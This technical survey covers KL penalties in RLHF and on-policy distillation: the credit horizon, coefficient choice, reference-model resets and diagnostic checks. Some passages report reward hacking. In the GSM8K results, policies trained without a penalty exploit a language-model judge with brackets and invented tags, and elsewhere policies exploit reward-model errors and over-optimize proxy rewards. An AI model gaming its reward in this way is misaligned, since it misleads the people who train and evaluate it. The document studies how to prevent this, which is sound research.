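Fu and colleagues tested the effect of noise on a toy problem, using a network with about 4,000 parameters to move a point along a line. In one task, the point starts at +2 and should reach −3; the other task is its mirror image. A separate teacher for each task supplied the log-ratios. With a discount of zero, the student learned to move towards both targets. With a discount of 1, it often settled in the wrong region. In several runs, the gradient variance was at least ten times as high with a discount of 0.75 or 1 as with smaller discounts. The student receives the task's identity as an input, so it should be able to imitate both teachers.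 Its poor results with long credit therefore seem to come from failing to reach the optimum, but a run with a good baseline would be needed to confirm this.

A critic is the standard remedy for such noise. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (Zhang, 2026) proposes one that predicts the sum of the remaining log-ratios, but presents it as an untested hypothesis. The survey also separates the horizon from the number of tokens compared at each position, two choices that discussions of stability often conflate. Fu and colleagues keep the penalty local and compare the two models on the teacher's 32 most likely tokens. This raised a 7B student's average on five mathematics benchmarks to 41.7%, from 36.4% with one sampled token. But ignoring mismatched special tokens raised the one-token version to 40.7%, so most of the gap came from those tokens and not from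 the horizon.

Later log-ratios can also be misleading. Liu and colleagues had a 1.5B student begin solutions to AIME problems and a 32B teacher finish them. The teacher reached the right answer less often as the student's part got longer. A curve fitted to the results falls from about 75% to 41%, with its midpoint at 7,400 tokens. After distillation, the drop was deeper, to 23%. A long sum therefore gives early tokens credit for later agreement with a teacher that has become less likely to reach the right answer.

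Liu and colleagues respond by looking only one token ahead. They keep the local penalty and also reward a token if the teacher is more confident about the next position after it than after the student's other likely choices. For a 7B student, the average score on six mathematics and programming benchmarks rose from 45.8% to 48.4%. The result suggests that a token's consequences can be useful for training when they are close enough to measure with little noise, although this reward is not a future KL penalty.

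### Group-relative credit in GR-OPD

Wang and colleagues start from the same whole-response sum of log-ratios as Tang and Munos, but their practical method changes it considerably. It first computes one score per response,

$$S_i = -\frac{\sum_{t=1}^{T_i} \gamma^{t-1}\, \ell_{i,t}}{\sum_{t=1}^{T_i} \gamma^{t-1}}$$

with $\gamma = 0.99$. Training directly on this score failed in all five pairings. The students' accuracy rose briefly and then fell, while their responses grew towards the limit of 28,672 tokens. GR-OPD therefore normalizes the scores within a group of eight responses, as GRPO does with rewards, except that in two of the pairings it keeps a quarter of the group's mean. Every token of a response gets the result as its weight. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

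| Teacher | Student | Local penalty | GR-OPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 23.3% | 27.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking off | Qwen3-1.7B, thinking off | 34.1% | 45.1% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off | Qwen3-1.7B, thinking off | 30.3% | 41.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking on | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 8.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking on | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 10.1% | 24.5% |

The gains are large, but they can't be attributed to the horizon alone, because the local version also lacked the group comparison and the division by the standard deviation. The local penalty was a weak baseline too. The two students scored 23.1% and 33.0% before distillation, so the penalty achieved little even where it didn't collapse. In the second pairing, GR-OPD raised the student's score above its teacher's 43.0%. Better imitation alone can't easily explain that, although the pre-distillation and teacher scores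 were measured under different length limits from the main results.

The discount in GR-OPD counts from the start of the response, whereas the one in earlier sections counts from the token that receives the credit. The first 100 tokens supply about 63% of the score of a long response, and the first 500 supply over 99%. The weight of a token at position 5,000 therefore depends almost entirely on what came before it. Wang and colleagues show that using such fixed weights amounts to minimizing a mixture of KL divergences over the beginnings of responses, so GR-OPD mainly changes which part of the response the student should imitate.

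Their own measurements suggest that a longer window could be useful. For a fixed set of responses, they averaged the log-ratios over only the first part of each response. These averages best distinguished correct from incorrect answers when they covered the first 1,500 to 3,000 tokens, depending on the pairing. The discount of 0.99 puts most of its weight on a much shorter stretch.

With a discount of 1, accuracy eventually fell and responses grew very long in all three pairings where Wang and colleagues made the comparison. This is limited evidence against long credit, because the score at that discount is a plain average over the response, and padding can lower the average while raising the sum. Suppose a response has 2,000 tokens with an average log-ratio of 0.05 nats, for a total of 100 nats. If the student appends 8,000 tokens of repetition, on which the two models differ by only 0.001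 nats per token, the sum rises to 108 nats but the average falls to about 0.011. The average rewards the padding, whereas the future cost would penalize it slightly. Wang and colleagues give a similar explanation for the growth in length, and it applies to their average more than to long credit in general.

### When both horizons have the same optimum

If the student matches the teacher at every prefix, the log-ratio is zero on every token. The local weights and future costs are then all zero, so neither method changes the student further. The updates have no noise either, because the weights are zero in every response, not just on average. If the student can adjust its probabilities at each prefix independently and keeps visiting every prefix, the local updates stop only at a perfect match. In that case, the horizon can affect only the speed and noise of training.

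A student much smaller than the teacher may be unable to match it. Suppose the teacher picks A or B as the first token with probability 1/2 each. After B, the student can imitate the teacher exactly, but after A, the KL divergence between them is at least 2 nats.

| | Local penalty | Future cost |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of A | 50% | 11.9% |
| KL at the first token (nats) | 0 | 0.33 |
| Expected KL afterwards (nats) | 1.00 | 0.24 |
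| Total KL (nats) | 1.00 | 0.57 |

Penalizing a token for the KL divergence that follows it teaches the student to avoid openings that it can't continue as the teacher would. This lowers the total KL divergence, as intended, but it can reduce accuracy. If A begins a careful method that the student can carry out only roughly, and B begins a guess, the local penalty may produce the more accurate student. Tang and Munos's 8B student probably couldn't match its 70B teacher exactly either, so their curves may reflect a difference in the optimum as well as in learning speed.

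Repetition is an extreme case of text that is easy to imitate. Suppose a student can't get its KL from the teacher below 0.05 nats per token when it reasons, so 2,000 tokens of reasoning add up to 100 nats. Falling into a loop might add 10 nats at the token that starts it and another 8 nats over 8,000 repeated tokens. A penalty that counts future KL would favour the loop, because 18 nats is less than 100. A local penalty would at least penalise the first token of the loop by the full 10 nats, regardless of the low KL that follows.

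Short credit doesn't reliably prevent loops, however. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (Cui, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used local penalties to distill Qwen3-4B into Qwen3-1.7B-Base. Afterwards, 99.4% of the student's responses hit the length limit and 38% were severely repetitive, although none of the teacher's own responses were. Even before training, the teacher's log-ratios favoured the student's overlong and repetitive responses. When responses that reached the limit were left out of training, average accuracy rose by 3.1 points, with the horizon still at zero.

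RLHF differs from distillation because its reference model is not the policy that training should reach. In the two-token tree from earlier sections, the optimal policy picks A 2% of the time, while the reference model picks it 50% of the time. If the optimal policy were available as a teacher, a student that started at 50% would get a local penalty of $\log(0.5/0.02)$, or 3.2 nats, whenever it chose A, and training would lower the probability of A until it reached 2%. In RLHF, the local penalty for A is computed against the reference model's 50%, and training with it leaves the probability at 48.9%.

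The teacher's 2% already reflects the later KL penalty for getting the reward after A. The reference model's 50% doesn't, so the policy has to learn about that penalty from later tokens. RLHF with a KL penalty is equivalent to distillation from the optimal policy, as the derivation of the posterior showed, but nobody has that policy's next-token probabilities. Good results with short credit in distillation therefore don't show that a local penalty is enough in RLHF, where the later log-ratios usually remain above zero on average even at the optimum.

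## Setting the coefficient and the reference model

In distillation, the coefficient only scales the updates, because there is no reward to weigh against the log-ratios. In RLHF, it determines how much a departure from the reference model must increase the reward to be worthwhile, and the choice of reference model determines what counts as a departure. The coefficient and the reference model also affect how much harm a short horizon does.

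### The coefficient as a price

The coefficient $\beta$ has units of reward per nat, so a policy change that adds $d$ nats of KL improves the objective only if it raises the expected reward by more than $\beta d$.

In the two-token tree, raising the probability of the rewarded token after A from 1% to 100% adds 4.6 nats of KL and 0.99 of expected reward, so it raises the objective only if $\beta$ is below about 0.21. After B, raising it from 50% to 100% adds 0.69 nats and 0.5 of expected reward, so it raises the objective at any $\beta$ below 0.72. The optimal policy usually raises the probability only part of the way to 100%. The KL and reward columns in the table are for the optimum of the full objective.

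| β | Probability of A at the optimum | Probability of A with a local penalty | KL at the first token | KL at the second token | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.4% | 33.1% | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.48 |
| 0.3 | 8.0% | 7.7% | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.91 |
| 0.1 | 1.97% | 48.9% | 0.60 | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| Close to 0 | 1.96% | 50.0% | 0.60 | 0.77 | 1.00 |

As $\beta$ approaches zero, the optimum approaches the reference model's distribution over successful responses, in which A has a 1.96% share. The total KL levels off at 1.37 nats because once the policy always earns the reward, moving further from the reference model can't increase it.

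The local penalty is nearly right at the two higher KL coefficients and badly wrong at the lower ones. When the coefficient is high, the policy rarely gets the reward after A, so the reward alone steers the first token towards B. The reward hardly favours B at low coefficients, because both routes then get almost the full reward. The close agreement at 0.3 is partly luck, since the second token happens to add about half a nat of KL on either route.

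The effect of $\beta$ depends on the scale of the reward. Multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect on the optimum as dividing $\beta$ by ten. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) trains a student model with a reward of unknown scale. The reward is the change that reinforcement learning made to a teacher's log-probabilities, which equals the teacher's reward divided by an unknown coefficient. No single $\beta$ can suit every pair of teacher and student, so the method adjusts $\beta$ during training.

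### The same number in different code

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.04 and the log-ratios average 0.02 nats per token. They then sum to 2 nats over a response of 100 tokens and 20 nats over one of 1,000 tokens. The table lists the resulting KL penalties in units of the original reward.

| Penalty | Charge for 100 tokens | Charge for 1,000 tokens | Price of one nat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the log-ratios | 0.08 | 0.80 | 0.04 |
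| Average of the log-ratios | 0.0008 | 0.0008 | 0.0004 or 0.00004 |
| Sum, with advantages divided by a spread of 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.02 |

With the sum, the longer response needs 0.72 more reward to offset its extra KL. With the average, the two responses receive the same penalty, so each nat is penalized one-tenth as much in the longer one. The average also favours padding, as in GR-OPD.

*CatalyticMLLM* (2026), a model for catalytic materials, averages the log-ratios in this way and describes the result as equivalent to a one-sample estimate of the KL divergence, but for a response of $T$ tokens the average is $1/T$ of that estimate. The published loss also adds this average directly. If the code differentiates the loss as written, the penalty is k1 in the loss, and its average gradient on fresh samples is zero at any $\beta$.

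Dividing the KL penalty by response length doesn't change its weight relative to the reward, as long as the reward is divided by the same amount. The GRPO objective in *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models* (2026) divides both by the response's length, so each token in a 1,000-token response gets a tenth of the weight of a token in a 100-token response. *DeepTool* (2026) instead divides both by the number of tokens in the whole group, so tokens in short and long responses count equally.

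The horizon changes how large a penalty each token receives. In this example, a local penalty averages 0.0008 per token. When a token's penalty also includes those of all later tokens, the first token of the longer response receives 0.80, a thousand times as much. Part of that is common to all responses and acts as a baseline, but a $\beta$ tuned for one horizon can still be far from right for the other.

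Dividing advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards makes the strength of the KL penalty relative to the reward depend on the pass rate. The earlier factor of $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ assumes large groups. *Policy Improvement Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the exact scaling of the reward gradient for a group of any size that contains at least one right and one wrong answer. For 16 responses to a question with a 99% pass rate, the scaling is about 25. But 85% of groups of 16 at this pass rate contain no wrong answer, and in those the KL term acts alone. If the code keeps them, the average scaling falls to 3.7. A nominal $\beta$ of 0.04 therefore acts like 0.011 if the code keeps groups with equal rewards, and like roughly 0.0016 if it skips them.

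An experiment with small models suggests that the effect is visible in training. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) measured how many groups with at least one success a run needed under different recipes, with 70 runs for each. Runs with both a KL penalty ($\beta = 1$) and a divided advantage needed about as many of these groups as runs with neither, as one would expect if the division cancels part of a very strong penalty.

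### Adaptive and fixed coefficients

Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same $\beta$ but different random seeds sometimes ended with quite different KL divergences, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore chose a target divergence and let a controller find the price:

$$\beta_{t+1} = (1 + 0.1\, e_t)\,\beta_t, \qquad e_t = \operatorname{clip}\big(K_t / K_{\text{goal}} - 1,\; \pm 0.2\big)$$

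Here $K_t$ is the measured KL divergence, $K_{\text{goal}}$ is the target, and clipping keeps the relative error $e_t$ within 20% in either direction. One experiment had a target KL of 8 nats. At a measured KL of 8.8 nats, the error is 10% and $\beta$ rises by 1%. At 10 nats or more, clipping limits the rise to 2% per update, so doubling $\beta$ takes at least 35 updates. In the tree, a target of 1 nat would give a $\beta$ of about 0.285. A target of 2 nats would drive $\beta$ towards zero, because the optimal policy's KL is only 1.37 nats even when $\beta$ is close to zero.

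The slow response can be a weakness. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) reports an ablation in which PPO with an adaptive controller and an initial $\beta$ of 0.05 lost reward midway through training. The paper attributes this to the policy having moved so far that the KL term dominated the reward. Without KL control, PPO reached a higher reward at a much higher divergence.

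Lambert's *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets* describes a return to small fixed coefficients or no KL penalty. The training library TRL has deleted its adaptive controller, and the library open-instruct uses a fixed default of 0.05. Some newer methods vary the coefficient by token, according to how certain the reference model is.

| System | β | Longest response in tokens | Penalty in |
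|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | 0.05 | 48 | Reward |
| Ouyang and colleagues | 0.02 | About 1,000 | Reward |
| *DeepSeekMath* | 0.04 | 1,024 | Loss |
| *DeepSeek-R1* | 0.001 | 65,536 | Loss |

These coefficients can't be used to rank the systems by how strongly they restrained the policy, because the reward scales, estimators and horizons differ. A sweep within one system is more informative. Ouyang and colleagues compared human ratings of InstructGPT models trained with different coefficients and found that values around 0.01 to 0.02 worked best, while 0 and 2 both gave poor results.

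### Resetting the reference model

With a fixed reference model, the log-ratios tend to grow as training continues. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), which trains reasoning models for an unusually long time, reports that the KL term can come to dominate the loss and shrink the policy's updates. To counter this, it periodically replaces the reference model with a recent copy of the policy and restarts the optimizer. *DeepSeek-R1* replaced its reference model every 400 steps in a run of 10,400 steps.

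Resetting the reference model to the current policy makes the two models identical, so every log-ratio is zero and past departures are no longer penalized. In the five-token response from earlier sections, most of the future penalty on the first two tokens came from token 3, and a reset removes it. Moving token 3 back to its old probability now counts as a departure. If the policy has already learned to exploit an error in the reward model, the penalty therefore discourages unlearning the exploit. The horizon stays the same, but the log-ratios measure only what has changed since the last reset.

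If every stage between resets reaches its optimum, the policy after $k$ stages is

$$\pi_k(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{k\, r(y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original reference model. One run with a coefficient of $\beta/k$ has the same optimum. In the tree, ten stages with a $\beta$ of 1 lead to the optimum for 0.1. The KL that training charges for over those stages adds up to only 0.36 nats, although the final policy is 1.37 nats from the original model.

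This equivalence assumes that each token's penalty includes the KL from later tokens. With a local penalty, resetting the reference model changes the final policy. The following figures for the tree are an original calculation, not a published result.

| Stages | β in each stage | Probability of A with a local penalty | Probability of A with the future cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 48.9% | 2.0% |
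| 2 | 0.2 | 12.0% | 2.0% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 3.4% | 2.0% |
| 10 | 1 | 2.5% | 2.0% |

In the early stages, the policy seldom gets the reward after A, so training favours B. Each reset builds that preference into the reference model. In a single stage with a low KL coefficient, the preference fades once the policy gets the reward after either token.

With many small stages, the local penalty leads to the optimum of the full objective. Let $q$ be the plain expected reward from a prefix. A small stage changes the log-probability of token $y_t$ by about $\big(q(y_{\le t}) - q(y_{<t})\big)/\beta$. Over a whole response these changes telescope:

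$$\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(q(y_{\le t}) - q(y_{<t})\big) = \frac{r(y) - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]}{\beta}$$

Each response therefore gains log-probability in proportion to its reward, as the full objective requires. This fits the earlier observation that the future part of the KL gradient is small while the policy is close to the reference model. It suggests a local penalty did less harm in *DeepSeek-R1* than it would have with a fixed reference. But the calculation assumes that each training stage runs to completion and that the policy can adjust every prefix independently.

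Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested reference resets on summaries of Reddit posts. A separate 8B reward model judged the summaries as a proxy for human preferences. For the 1B Pythia model, they tried coefficients from 0.03 to 0.08 with a fixed reference and from 0.2 to 0.4 with a reset every 200 steps. Resets raised the model's win rate against reference summaries from 62.2% to 78.1%. Resets also helped Pythia 2.8B and Qwen2.5-0.5B, but Qwen2.5-1.5B scored about 82% with or without them.

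Ackermann and colleagues found that no fixed-reference coefficient they tried did as well as resets, although the formula above implies that a lower one should. Lowering $\beta$ in steps, so that the optimum matched that of the resets at every stage, closed only part of the gap. They also compared a run with resets at $\beta = 0.3$ to a fixed-reference run at $\beta = 0.06$. After 1,200 steps the training reward was similar, but the judging model scored the run with resets much higher. They attribute the gain to training dynamics. Long stages lead to flat regions, where small parameter changes barely affect the reward, and the reward model made fewer errors in those regions.

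The short horizon could be part of the explanation. Their code put the penalty in the loss, where it is local, while their argument for equal optima treats the whole response as one action. In the tree, ten local stages reach almost the same reward as one local stage at a tenth of the coefficient, but with a total KL of 1.37 nats instead of 2.58. A run with the future KL penalty in the reward could test this. However, their own account better fits their finding that, with the total number of steps held constant, longer stages generally did better than more frequent resets.

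Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, give another reason why objectives with the same optimum can lead to different results. They construct a problem in which the original model needs at most six attempts, on average, to produce a best response. Even with exact gradients, training with a fixed reference initially makes that response exponentially rare while the expected reward keeps rising, and then takes exponentially many steps to recover it. For the policy to come within $\varepsilon$ of the highest reward, $\beta$ has to be roughly as small as $\varepsilon$, and a penalty that weak does little until the best response has already become rare.

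Resetting the reference model allows a strong penalty at every stage. If $C$ is the average number of attempts that the original model needs, the policy after $t$ exact stages is within $\beta \log(C)/t$ of the highest expected reward. With $C = 6$ and $\beta = 1$, 18 stages bring it within 0.1. Huang and colleagues prove similar guarantees for simplified versions of PPO and GRPO with approximate stages. The failure with a fixed reference is a worst case on a constructed problem, so it doesn't show how often real training fails this way. Their theory also treats a response as one action, so it doesn't cover how to assign credit to individual tokens.

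### A moving reference

A reference model can also follow the policy continuously. Zhang and Ba update its parameters as an exponential moving average, $\theta_{\text{ref}} \leftarrow \eta\, \theta_{\text{ref}} + (1-\eta)\, \theta$. This needs no more memory than a fixed reference, since both store one set of reference parameters. They recommend an $\eta$ of 0.99 with an update every ten steps, so an old policy's share of the average halves about every 690 steps.

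The lag $\delta$ is the difference between the policy's parameters and the reference model's. Along one direction in parameter space, with learning rate $\alpha$, reward gradient $g$ and curvature $\kappa$ of the KL divergence, it develops as

$$\delta_{t+1} = (\eta - \alpha\beta\kappa)\, \delta_t + \alpha g$$

The lag settles if $\alpha\beta\kappa$ is below $1 + \eta$ in the direction with the greatest curvature. It settles smoothly if $\alpha\beta\kappa$ is at most $\eta$, oscillates as it settles if $\alpha\beta\kappa$ is between $\eta$ and $1 + \eta$, and grows without bound if $\alpha\beta\kappa$ is above $1 + \eta$. With $\eta = 0.99$, the threshold is 1.99, compared with 2 for a fixed reference, so averaging barely tightens the condition. The derivation assumes that the gradient and curvature change slowly.

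The same equation shows what happens to the coefficient. Once the lag has settled, each step moves the policy by

$$\alpha g\, \frac{1-\eta}{1-\eta+\alpha\beta\kappa}$$

With a fixed reference, $\eta$ is 1 and the policy stops where the penalty balances the reward, so $\beta$ limits how far the policy can move. With a moving reference, the policy keeps going, and a larger $\beta$ only slows it down. For example, if $\eta$ is 0.99 and $\alpha\beta\kappa$ is 0.01, the policy moves at half the speed it would have without a penalty.

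Using a local penalty, Zhang and Ba measured gains in mathematics, including in the chance of at least one correct answer in 16 attempts. The future part that a local penalty omits is small when the reference stays close to the policy, so their success with local penalties may not carry over to a fixed reference.

### Training without a penalty

The GRPO variant DAPO sets $\beta$ to zero, as do many 2026 recipes. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) did so because its two H100 processors had too little memory for both a policy and a reference model. The GLM-5 team removed the penalty to make the policy improve faster, according to Lambert. *DeepTool* only lists a coefficient of 0 in its training settings. GLM-5 and Kimi K3 still limit drift from the sampling policy. They check each token separately and mask its gradient if the current policy and the sampling policy disagree too much on it.

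One reason to set $\beta$ to zero is that a KL penalty has less to prevent when rewards are reliable. Training can also remain stable without the penalty. Lambert shows an OLMo-2-7B run with $\beta = 0$ in which the reward rose over about a million episodes, while the KL divergence rose and then fluctuated.

Other runs need a KL penalty. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO without a KL term collapsed when the reward came only at the end of an episode, and its error grew during training. A $\beta$ of 0.04 prevented this. The penalty was relative to the policy that generated the current batch, because the models were trained from scratch and had no earlier model to stay close to. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) reports that, with too small a coefficient, a model trained to judge other models' answers collapsed on a few parts of the test benchmarks and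 became biased towards some domains.

For tool-using agents, the main danger may be drift from the sampling policy. Lambert reports that TMax, which dropped the KL penalty, showed no instability below five turns but increasing instability past ten.

### What a stronger penalty buys

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found that a KL penalty acted much like early stopping. They trained against one reward model and measured the result with a second, "gold" model that stood in for human judgement. At a given KL distance from the original model, runs with a penalty had no better gold score than runs without one, so stopping an unpenalized run at that distance would have worked just as well. Lambert, by contrast, writes that a higher penalty reduces over-optimization at a given KL distance, but that training may take more steps to reach that distance.

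In a more recent test, Ackermann and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on AlpacaFarm instructions, stopping every run early based on its win rate during training and tuning the coefficient for each model size. If the penalty did nothing beyond early stopping, it should have made little difference in these runs. The researchers also trained the models on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, with either a program or a language model checking the answers.

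| Task | Model | No penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, win rate | 0.5B | 12.8% | 16.9% |
| AlpacaFarm, win rate | 1.5B | 21.7% | 27.6% |
| AlpacaFarm, win rate | 3B | 44.2% | 52.8% |
| GSM8K with a program, accuracy | 0.5B | 52.1% | 44.2% |
| GSM8K with a program, accuracy | 1.5B | 72.9% | 72.4% |
| GSM8K with a language model, accuracy | 0.5B | 20.7% | 24.2% |
| GSM8K with a language model, accuracy | 1.5B | 1.9% | 55.5% |

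The AlpacaFarm results qualify the early finding without refuting it. The penalty helped at every size even though all runs stopped early, so here it did more than end training at the right moment. But Gao and colleagues compared runs at the same KL divergence, and this comparison doesn't. Searching over several coefficients also gave the penalized runs more chances to do well. Resets, which scored 17.4%, 27.1% and 49.2%, had no consistent advantage, so their large gains on Reddit summaries don't carry over to every task.

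On GSM8K, whether the penalty helped depended on how easily the policy could exploit the reward. When a program checked the answers, the penalty lowered the smaller model's score by 8 points. When a language model judged them, policies trained without the penalty learned to exploit the judge by adding brackets and invented tags, and the larger model ended far below the 37.5% it had scored before training. All these runs used a coefficient of 0.05 or 0, without tuning. Because a correct answer earned a reward of 2, a coefficient of 0.05 was equivalent to 0.025 with a reward of 1. Formatting could add another 3 to the reward.

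Even a well-chosen coefficient limits only the policy's distance from the original model. A fixed coefficient gives two equally large departures the same penalty, even if the reward model is accurate after one and wrong after the other. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) compared KL penalties of different strengths and found that they kept the gold reward rising only while the policy stayed close to its starting point. The paper's own method estimates where the reward model has enough data to be reliable, and it avoided over-optimization at larger KL divergences.

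## Checking which tokens bear the penalty

Two training programs with the same coefficient, estimator and reference model can still penalize different tokens, and neither will raise an error. The checks below start with a toy model that runs in seconds and end with resampling from a trained language model, which can take hours.

### A model small enough to enumerate

*A Comedy of Estimators* includes a model whose exact KL gradient is easy to calculate. It writes sequences of zeros and ones, and the probability of a one at position $t$ depends on $c_{t-1}$, the number of ones so far:

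$$p_t = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a + b\, c_{t-1})}}$$

The reference model has the same form, with its own values of $a$ and $b$. The researchers drew 1,000 sequences from the policy, estimated the gradient with k1 and k3 in the reward and in the loss, and repeated this 200 times. With k1 in the reward, the average estimate was close to the exact gradient. The bias was largest with k3 in the reward. Putting k1 in the loss gave less noise but a large bias.

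The model can also be used to find the horizon with just two tokens, because $b$ lets an early token change later probabilities. The reference model gives zero and one equal probability at both positions. The policy has $a = 0$ and $b = \log 9$, so it does the same for the first token, but after a one it picks another one 90% of the time. The KL divergence is 0.184 nats, all of it at the second token. The table gives the average gradient of the penalty, with a coefficient of 1, for several versions of the code. These values were calculated for this report.

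| What the code does | Gradient for $a$ | Gradient for $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| Sums log-ratios from the token to the end (exact) | 0.191 | 0.099 |
| Uses only the token's own log-ratio | 0.099 | 0.099 |
| Starts the sum one token too late | 0.092 | 0 |
| Puts k1 in the loss | 0 | 0 |
| Puts k3 in the loss | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| Puts k3 in the reward | −0.009 | −0.101 |

Raising $a$ makes a 1 more likely at the first position, which leads to more KL at the second. A local penalty omits this effect, so its gradient for $a$ is only about half the correct value. Its gradient for $b$ is correct because $b$ doesn't affect the first token. A local penalty would therefore pass a test of $b$ alone, and k3 in the loss would almost pass a test of $a$ alone.

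With 1,000 sequences, the standard error for $a$ is 0.006 with k1 in the reward and 0.025 with k3 in the loss, so we can't distinguish 0.191 from 0.200 using one batch. Averaging over 200 batches reduces the errors to about 0.0004 and 0.002. We can also avoid sampling noise by passing all four sequences through the code and weighting each by its probability. This is still practical for ten-token responses, since there are only 1,024 of them.

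It is best to start with clipping, reward normalization and division by length switched off, then add them back one at a time. In this example, dividing by length should halve both gradients, and padding the sequences should leave them unchanged.

Another quick test is to check the log-ratios before the first update. The policy and the reference model are identical at that point, so every log-ratio should be zero. Tiny nonzero values can come from rounding. In *What Broke & Why*, a book of lessons from small-scale training runs, Verma (2026) reports that switching between 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic changed a near-zero KL enough to reverse a decision about a model. Larger values suggest that the code scores the two models differently, for example at different temperatures.

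### Where the policy has moved

During training, the code can log the KL at each position and the share of the total KL that comes from the top few percent of positions. The exact KL over the vocabulary is best for this, because log-ratios for single tokens can be negative, which could make the top positions' share exceed 100%.

Verma measured such shares for Qwen3-14B after reinforcement learning on mathematics. The original model wrote the first 64 tokens of a response to each of 32 problems, always choosing its most likely token, and Verma compared each token's log-probability under the two models. The top 5% of tokens accounted for 49.9% of the change in log-probability, and the top 10% for 70.3%. The half of the tokens where the original model was less certain accounted for 99.8%. Some of this is due to the measurement itself, because a token that already has a probability near 1 can't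 become much more likely. The measurement also used only text from the original model, and only the beginning of each response.

In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), Meng, Huang and colleagues instead used text from the trained models. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained by reinforcement learning, a DAPO model with no KL penalty and a SimpleRL model with tighter constraints. They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL that can't exceed 0.69 nats. On AIME 2024, it was close to zero at more than 83% of positions for the DAPO model and more than 98% for the SimpleRL model. On average, both models had changed most at the start of a response, less in the middle, and slightly more again near the end, but individual responses varied widely.

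Training mostly changed the model's choice among tokens that were already likely. Where the divergence was above 0.1, the trained model's most likely token was among the original model's top three more than 80% of the time with DAPO and 90% with SimpleRL.

### How much of the concentration comes from the penalty

The DAPO model shows that training can leave most positions almost unchanged without any KL penalty. At most, the penalty could explain the difference between DAPO's 83% and SimpleRL's 98%, and even that is doubtful because the two models also had different training data and clipping. The DAPO model also improved far more, to about 45% on AIME 2024 compared with 26% for SimpleRL, and a model that has changed less overall will have more positions near zero.

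Clipping alone can have this effect. When Meng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same data with two clipping limits, the stricter limit left more positions unchanged, although the remaining changes were larger. They didn't compare two runs that differed only in the KL penalty, so we can't measure how much of the effect comes from the penalty.

Even without a penalty, reinforcement learning should concentrate its changes on a few tokens, because the policy can learn only from tokens it samples. If it has two options with probabilities of 99.9% and 0.1%, the average update to their logits is proportional to $0.999 \times 0.001$, or about 0.001. At 50/50 the factor is 0.25, so the same difference in reward has about 250 times the effect. In the comparison by Meng and colleagues, supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate given text instead of learning from its own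 samples, changed many more positions than reinforcement learning did.

A KL penalty can favour spreading a change over several tokens, because the KL of a small change grows roughly with the square of its size. If changing the distributions at two tokens by half as much each had the same effect as changing the distribution at one, the total penalty would be about half as large. Changes concentrated in a few tokens are therefore poor evidence that a penalty is working, or that its horizon is short.

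### Splitting the token weight

The KL log records where the policy moved but not which tokens training penalized for it. To find that out, the code should log the reward and KL parts of each token weight separately. Call the KL part $c_t$. With a penalty that runs to the end of the response and no discount, neighbouring tokens satisfy

$$c_t - c_{t+1} = -\beta\, \ell_t$$

In the five-token response from earlier sections, the KL parts of tokens 3 and 4 are −0.23 and −0.03. Subtracting the second from the first gives −0.20, which is $-\beta$ times token 3's log-ratio of 2.0. With a local penalty, the KL part $c_t$ itself would equal $-\beta\ell_t$. If every token were penalized for the whole response, neighbouring KL parts would be equal.

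When the penalty is in the loss, the KL part doesn't appear in the advantage, but the code can recover it by differentiating the penalty alone with respect to each token's log-probability. A critic makes it harder to separate the KL part from the reward part, because its single prediction combines future rewards and future penalties. A second critic that predicts only the penalties would separate them. Without one, the log can show only the observed rewards and penalties separately.

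| Fault | In the two-token model | In the logs of a real run |
|---|---|---|
| Local penalty where the full horizon was intended | Gradient for $a$ is about half the exact value | KL part depends only on the token's own log-ratio |
| Past penalties included | Right on average, but noisier | KL part is the same throughout a response |
| k1 in the loss | Both gradients average to zero | KL part is $-\beta$ everywhere, whatever the log-ratio |
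| k3 in the reward | Both gradients are negative | Tokens that have become rarer get a penalty instead of a bonus |
| Penalty subtracted before dividing by the standard deviation | Gradients change with the spread of the rewards | Large positive and negative weights even when all responses are correct |
| Padding or tool output in the sum | Adding padding changes the weights | KL part jumps at tokens that the policy didn't write |
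| Low lambda and a poor critic | Only part of the later penalty reaches the first token | KL part fades with distance from a departure |

Some of these patterns can be intentional. DeepSeek, for instance, argued for local penalties on the grounds that long responses shouldn't accumulate penalties. The log shows only which penalty the code applies, not whether that choice was deliberate.

### Resampling from a changed token

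Even correct weights are noisy, and a single response can't show what would have happened after a different token, but resampling can. At a position where the policy gives two tokens a reasonable probability, you can force each token in turn, sample many continuations from the policy, and average their total KL from the next position to the end. The difference between the two averages, multiplied by $\beta$, is how much choosing one token over the other changes the future penalty.

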